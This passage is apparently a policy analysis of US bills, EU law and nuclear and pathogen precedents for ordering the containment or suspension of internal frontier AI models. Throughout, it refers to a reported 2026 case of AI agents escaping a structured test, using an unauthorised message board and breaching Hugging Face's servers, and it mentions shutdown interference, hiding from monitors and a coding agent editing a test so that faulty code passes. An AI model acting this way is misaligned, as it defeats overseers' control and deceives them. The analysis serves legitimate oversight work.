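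An order is possible only after a "covered incident". This includes interference with a shutdown, hiding from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. It also includes loss of control, where the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach grew out of a structured test, so OpenAI could have argued that the bill did not apply. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the agents were no longer in one when they entered Hugging Face's servers. Lieu's published text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face or OpenAI had disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably did not have such an escape in mind.

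After receiving an order, a company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the department would have five days to decide. The company would have to comply while it waited. It could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. It would have to preserve the model's weights and usage data, and the department would check compliance by audit, on-site inspection or other forensic means. Defying the order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, the smallest company the bill covers would lose a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days.

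Few companies have enough revenue for the bill to cover them. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget called the revenue threshold "very, very high" and thought it should reassure ordinary businesses that use AI. The threshold would also exclude a well-funded laboratory with an extremely capable model but no sales.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January, according to Broadband Breakfast. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus that month, which may help him if he has to reintroduce the bill.

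### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Because the power covers both development and use, nobody would have to decide which of the two an evaluation like the one IM1 escaped from counts as.

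The standard is high because the bill defines catastrophic risk using the same thresholds as the state laws: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July breach caused far less harm than that. The secretary would have had to find that the same agents might soon do something much worse. That finding would be plausible, since the agents had broken into a company serving many other developers, but it would be easy to dispute.

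Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It takes effect at once, and the secretary can serve it without warning if the danger leaves no time for one. The developer has until 11 March to ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If the developer asks on the last day, the secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless the secretary has issued a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Except on constitutional grounds, the developer can challenge either order in court only after the final order is issued, so if the secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court could review it on ordinary grounds.

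This bill deals with copies more thoroughly than the other two do. An order would cover any version that the developer makes by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the model, as well as later models trained "in substantial part" on the original's output. It would not cover a successor that the developer had trained before receiving the order, unless the secretary named it. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helps the developer break it, which could include a cloud company that hosts the weights.

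| | Risk Evaluation Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Secretary of energy | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Power to stop a model | None | After an incident outside testing | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Internal-only models | Disclosure duties apply | Perhaps, if the company also sells AI | Yes |
| Copies and successors | No rule | No rule | Modified versions and most later derivatives |
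| Preserving the weights | No rule | Required | No rule for emergency orders |
| Deletion | No power | No express power | No power |
| Maximum civil penalty | No maximum; at least $1 million a day for withholding information | $20 million a day for defying an order | $10 million a day for defying an order |

Wilfully violating a FRONTIER order would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Executives might take that more seriously than a daily fine on the company.

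The bill would also help the secretary find out about internal models. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one had occurred. The definition includes "loss of control" even if nobody is hurt, so it would cover an escape that might go unreported under the three state laws. The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to assess their internal use at least every six months. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. Embedded evaluators such as METR have no official with comparable powers to report to.

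These duties might have made a difference in 2026, depending on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill does not define. If the term covered the agents' use of an unauthorised message board in late May, OpenAI would have had to report more than a month before the attack. If loss of control began only when OpenAI traced the breach to its own model on 20 July, the report would have been due on 23 July, by which time OpenAI had already stopped work with the model family.

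The bill also has gaps for internal models. Officials could raise its computing threshold but not lower it, so an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would not be covered until Congress acted. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on a web forum, points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. Employees may be the only independent source of information about a secret model. They could still report incidents, but the bill would not protect their jobs if they did.

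Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed in August for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws where they are more protective, but Broadband Breakfast found no new bill text by the end of the month.

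### A smaller change in the EU

European lawmakers could settle most of the dispute over whether the AI Act covers internal use by changing a few provisions. The July 2026 amendment appears to have left that dispute open. Adding general-purpose models to the part of Article 2(1)(a) on putting systems into service would cover a developer's own use of a model in the Union. Lawmakers would also need to amend Article 93 so that the Commission could restrict a model's use as well as its availability on the market. They would have to narrow the exclusion for models "used for research" too, or developers would rely on it. The new wording would still cover only use in the Union, so it would do little about a model that runs in California and that no employee in Europe uses.

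### How regulators stop a nuclear plant

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has suggested that AI developers learn from the strict safeguards of nuclear and biological research as the risks of their own work grow. Both fields also show how the law can regulate possession and operation directly.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a licence to possess or operate a reactor in the United States, even if it never sells any electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can suspend the licence with a written order that sets out the violation or hazard. The order normally takes effect only after the operator has had a chance to ask for a hearing. If public safety requires it, or the violation was wilful, the NRC can make the order effective immediately.

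The operator can then ask a hearing panel to lift the order's immediate effect while the rest of the case continues. It must argue that the NRC acted on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. The test is roughly whether a reasonably cautious person with the same trustworthy information would think the order necessary. The FRONTIER Act's standard probably comes from this one, since the words are the same. The reactor must stay off while the panel decides, and NRC inspectors working at the plant can see whether it does.

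In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, although there had been no accident. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. An AI authority with the same power could have acted on the alert of 27 June that was dismissed at OpenAI, if it had known about it.

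### How regulators stop work on dangerous pathogens

American laboratories must register with the federal government before they possess, use or transfer any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus. The FBI checks everyone with access. Each laboratory must keep an inventory, name an official responsible for compliance, and allow inspections, which may be unannounced. Possession without registration is a crime even if the pathogen stays in storage.

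The authorities can suspend a registration to protect public health. The laboratory must immediately stop using the pathogen, secure it against theft or release, and follow the government's instructions for handling it, which may include destroying it or sending it elsewhere. The laboratory can appeal, but must stop work first. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted this research at the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of problems with the system that decontaminated its wastewater. The laboratory had no product or customers, and the authorities knew of no infection outside it. It resumed some work after about four months.

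An order to stop, secure and await instructions would suit an internal model well, as OpenAI's quarantine of IM1 suggests.

### Where the comparisons fail

It is harder to verify that an AI model has been shut down than a nuclear reactor, because the model can be copied. An NRC inspector who sees a cold reactor knows that the plant has stopped, but an idle server shows only that the model is not running there. Theft is also harder to detect, because copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, while stealing fissile material leaves a shortfall that nuclear regulators can find by weighing and measuring.

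Pathogens are a closer match for model weights because they also multiply. Regulators track vials, freezers and people rather than counting viruses. An AI authority could require a register of every place that holds a full copy of the weights and everyone who can decrypt one. The register would depend on the company's honesty and care, and even OpenAI at first missed a saved version when it shut down IM1's family.

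Checking that a model is not in use is more practical than checking that no copy exists. A large model needs many specialised chips to do much work, and data centres log what those chips run. An inspector with access to the logs could spot a model still doing a company's research. It would be much harder to spot a small model trained on the large model's output, or a brief run of the large model on rented servers abroad.

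A model may also change every day, while a nuclear licence describes a fixed plant. AI law could borrow from US nuclear law, which lets operators alter a plant without permission if the change does not meaningfully increase the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Operators must keep records of these changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can inspect. Engineers can usually predict what a new valve will do, but AI developers often cannot predict what another week of training will do, so the authority would have to rely more on tests after each significant change.

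The biggest difference is how far experts agree. Physicists know how a reactor melts down and doctors know what Ebola does, but AI researchers still disagree about which test results show that a model is dangerous. Any official who signs a stop order will therefore have to defend a judgement that some experts reject.

### Objections to regulating internal use

A stop order would quickly disrupt safety research, because researchers have to run a dangerous model to find out why it is dangerous. Broad definitions could also interrupt ordinary work. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a coding agent that edited a test so that its faulty program passed would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal, which counts as a loss of control. Narrow orders would avoid much of this disruption. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary restrict a model for particular people or purposes, so an order could stop agents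 from writing the company's code but still let a small team study the model on isolated machines.

The objection that nobody knows how to measure the danger is harder to answer. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, objects that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act makes this worse in one respect, because it requires the secretary to prepare a technical assessment before a final order only if the department has published methods for one. A secretary who never published any would have less to prove. Still, uncertainty is a poor reason to have no power at all. The NRC could see that sleeping operators were a hazard without a theory of accidents, and an agent inside another company's servers is a similarly obvious hazard.

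Companies also worry about their secrets. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Department of Energy demand a model's weights, and every extra copy gives spies another target. The department already protects nuclear weapon designs, so it is better prepared than most agencies to protect weights. But it seldom needs its own copy, because inspectors can test a model on the developer's machines and an order to stop using a model doesn't require a transfer of weights.

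A suspension could also set a company back against its rivals, particularly if the model does much of the company's research, and each renewal would set it back further. Chinese developers can use their own models internally with few restrictions, and an American order would not slow them. But an order under either House bill would cover only named models at one company, which could keep using its others. A rival might also gain more from stealing a model that its developer cannot contain than from a six-week pause in the developer's work.

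The possibility of abuse deserves more weight than the other objections. In the headline of *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) warns of a law that "Would Let Government Shut Down AI Technology on a Whim". This fear has some basis, since a court ruled that the government retaliated against Anthropic, and Commerce issued a sudden export order in June. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a stronger power, and the Commerce secretary could overrule the new under secretary for AI security that the bill would create.

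Its supporters can point to the clause that makes section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any order that bypassed that section. The secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish final orders. This would be an improvement on unpublished export letters, which developers cannot appeal. But an official could avoid the clause by giving another reason for the restriction. Lutnick's June letter was based on foreign military intelligence, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

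### What the Constitution would allow

Congress can very probably regulate a model that never leaves the company. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a limit on wheat that a farmer grew to use on his own farm, because such wheat affects the national market when many farmers grow it. Congress's power is much clearer over an internal model that writes the code for a commercial product.

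The right to a fair procedure limits how long an official can act alone. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous surface mines before any hearing. Mine operators could get a decision on temporary relief within five days. A court could well find the FRONTIER Act's process too slow, because a developer might wait more than five weeks for a decision from an official the secretary appoints, and longer for a judge.

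An order that punished a company for its opinions would violate the First Amendment even if a statute authorized it. On-site inspections may need a warrant unless Congress treats frontier AI as a closely regulated industry. The government would probably not have to compensate a company for suspending its model, and might not have to even for destroying it. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down cedar trees that carried a disease deadly to nearby apple orchards, without paying the owners. But Virginia faced a clear danger and had no milder remedy, while an AI developer can offer to store its model securely instead.

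### What a workable power would contain

A workable law would cover any developer that trains or holds a frontier model, and would state that it applies whether or not the model is released. A computation threshold could determine which developers must register and report, provided that the authority could lower it as well as raise it. The authority should also be able to add a smaller model if a published test shows that it has dangerous abilities.

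The threshold for intervention should be well below $1 billion in damage. If a model escapes its test environment or evades monitoring, the authority should be able to order containment, such as cutting off the model's internet access and revoking its permissions. To order a full suspension, the authority would need evidence that continued training or use could seriously harm people outside the company. A model's behavior in a structured test should count as grounds for intervention as soon as its effects leave the test environment.

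"Adequate evidence" is about the right standard for an interim order, because an authority that waited for proof would usually act too late. An order lasting more than a few weeks should require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The authority should have to publish its methods in advance, and each order should state what the developer must do to have it lifted.

An interim order would take effect on delivery and expire after perhaps 14 days unless a judge extended it. It should allow safety research on isolated machines. It should also cover training as well as use, because a developer could otherwise obey a shutdown while continuing to train the same model.

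The order would apply to every saved version and copy, and to any model the developer made by modifying the original. A senior executive would have to sign a list of those copies, their locations and the people who hold the keys, with criminal penalties for a false list. Models trained on any of the original's output are harder to regulate, because banning them automatically could take a harmless public product away from millions of people. The authority should have to name each of these models and show that the model shares the original's danger, even if it already existed when the order arrived.

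The developer would keep at least one encrypted copy of the weights, along with the logs and the agents' notes, so that investigators could run the model again. The company and a court-appointed custodian could each hold part of the key, so that neither could restart the model alone. Only a court should be able to order deletion, and only once the evidence is no longer needed for investigations or lawsuits and locked storage has failed or clearly would fail.

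A judge with security clearance should hear the developer's appeal within a few days, in private where necessary. The authority would carry the burden of proof, and the order would stay in force during the hearing. The court should also be able to review an order that has already expired. Otherwise, an official could stop a critic's model for two weeks, let the order lapse and never have to defend it.
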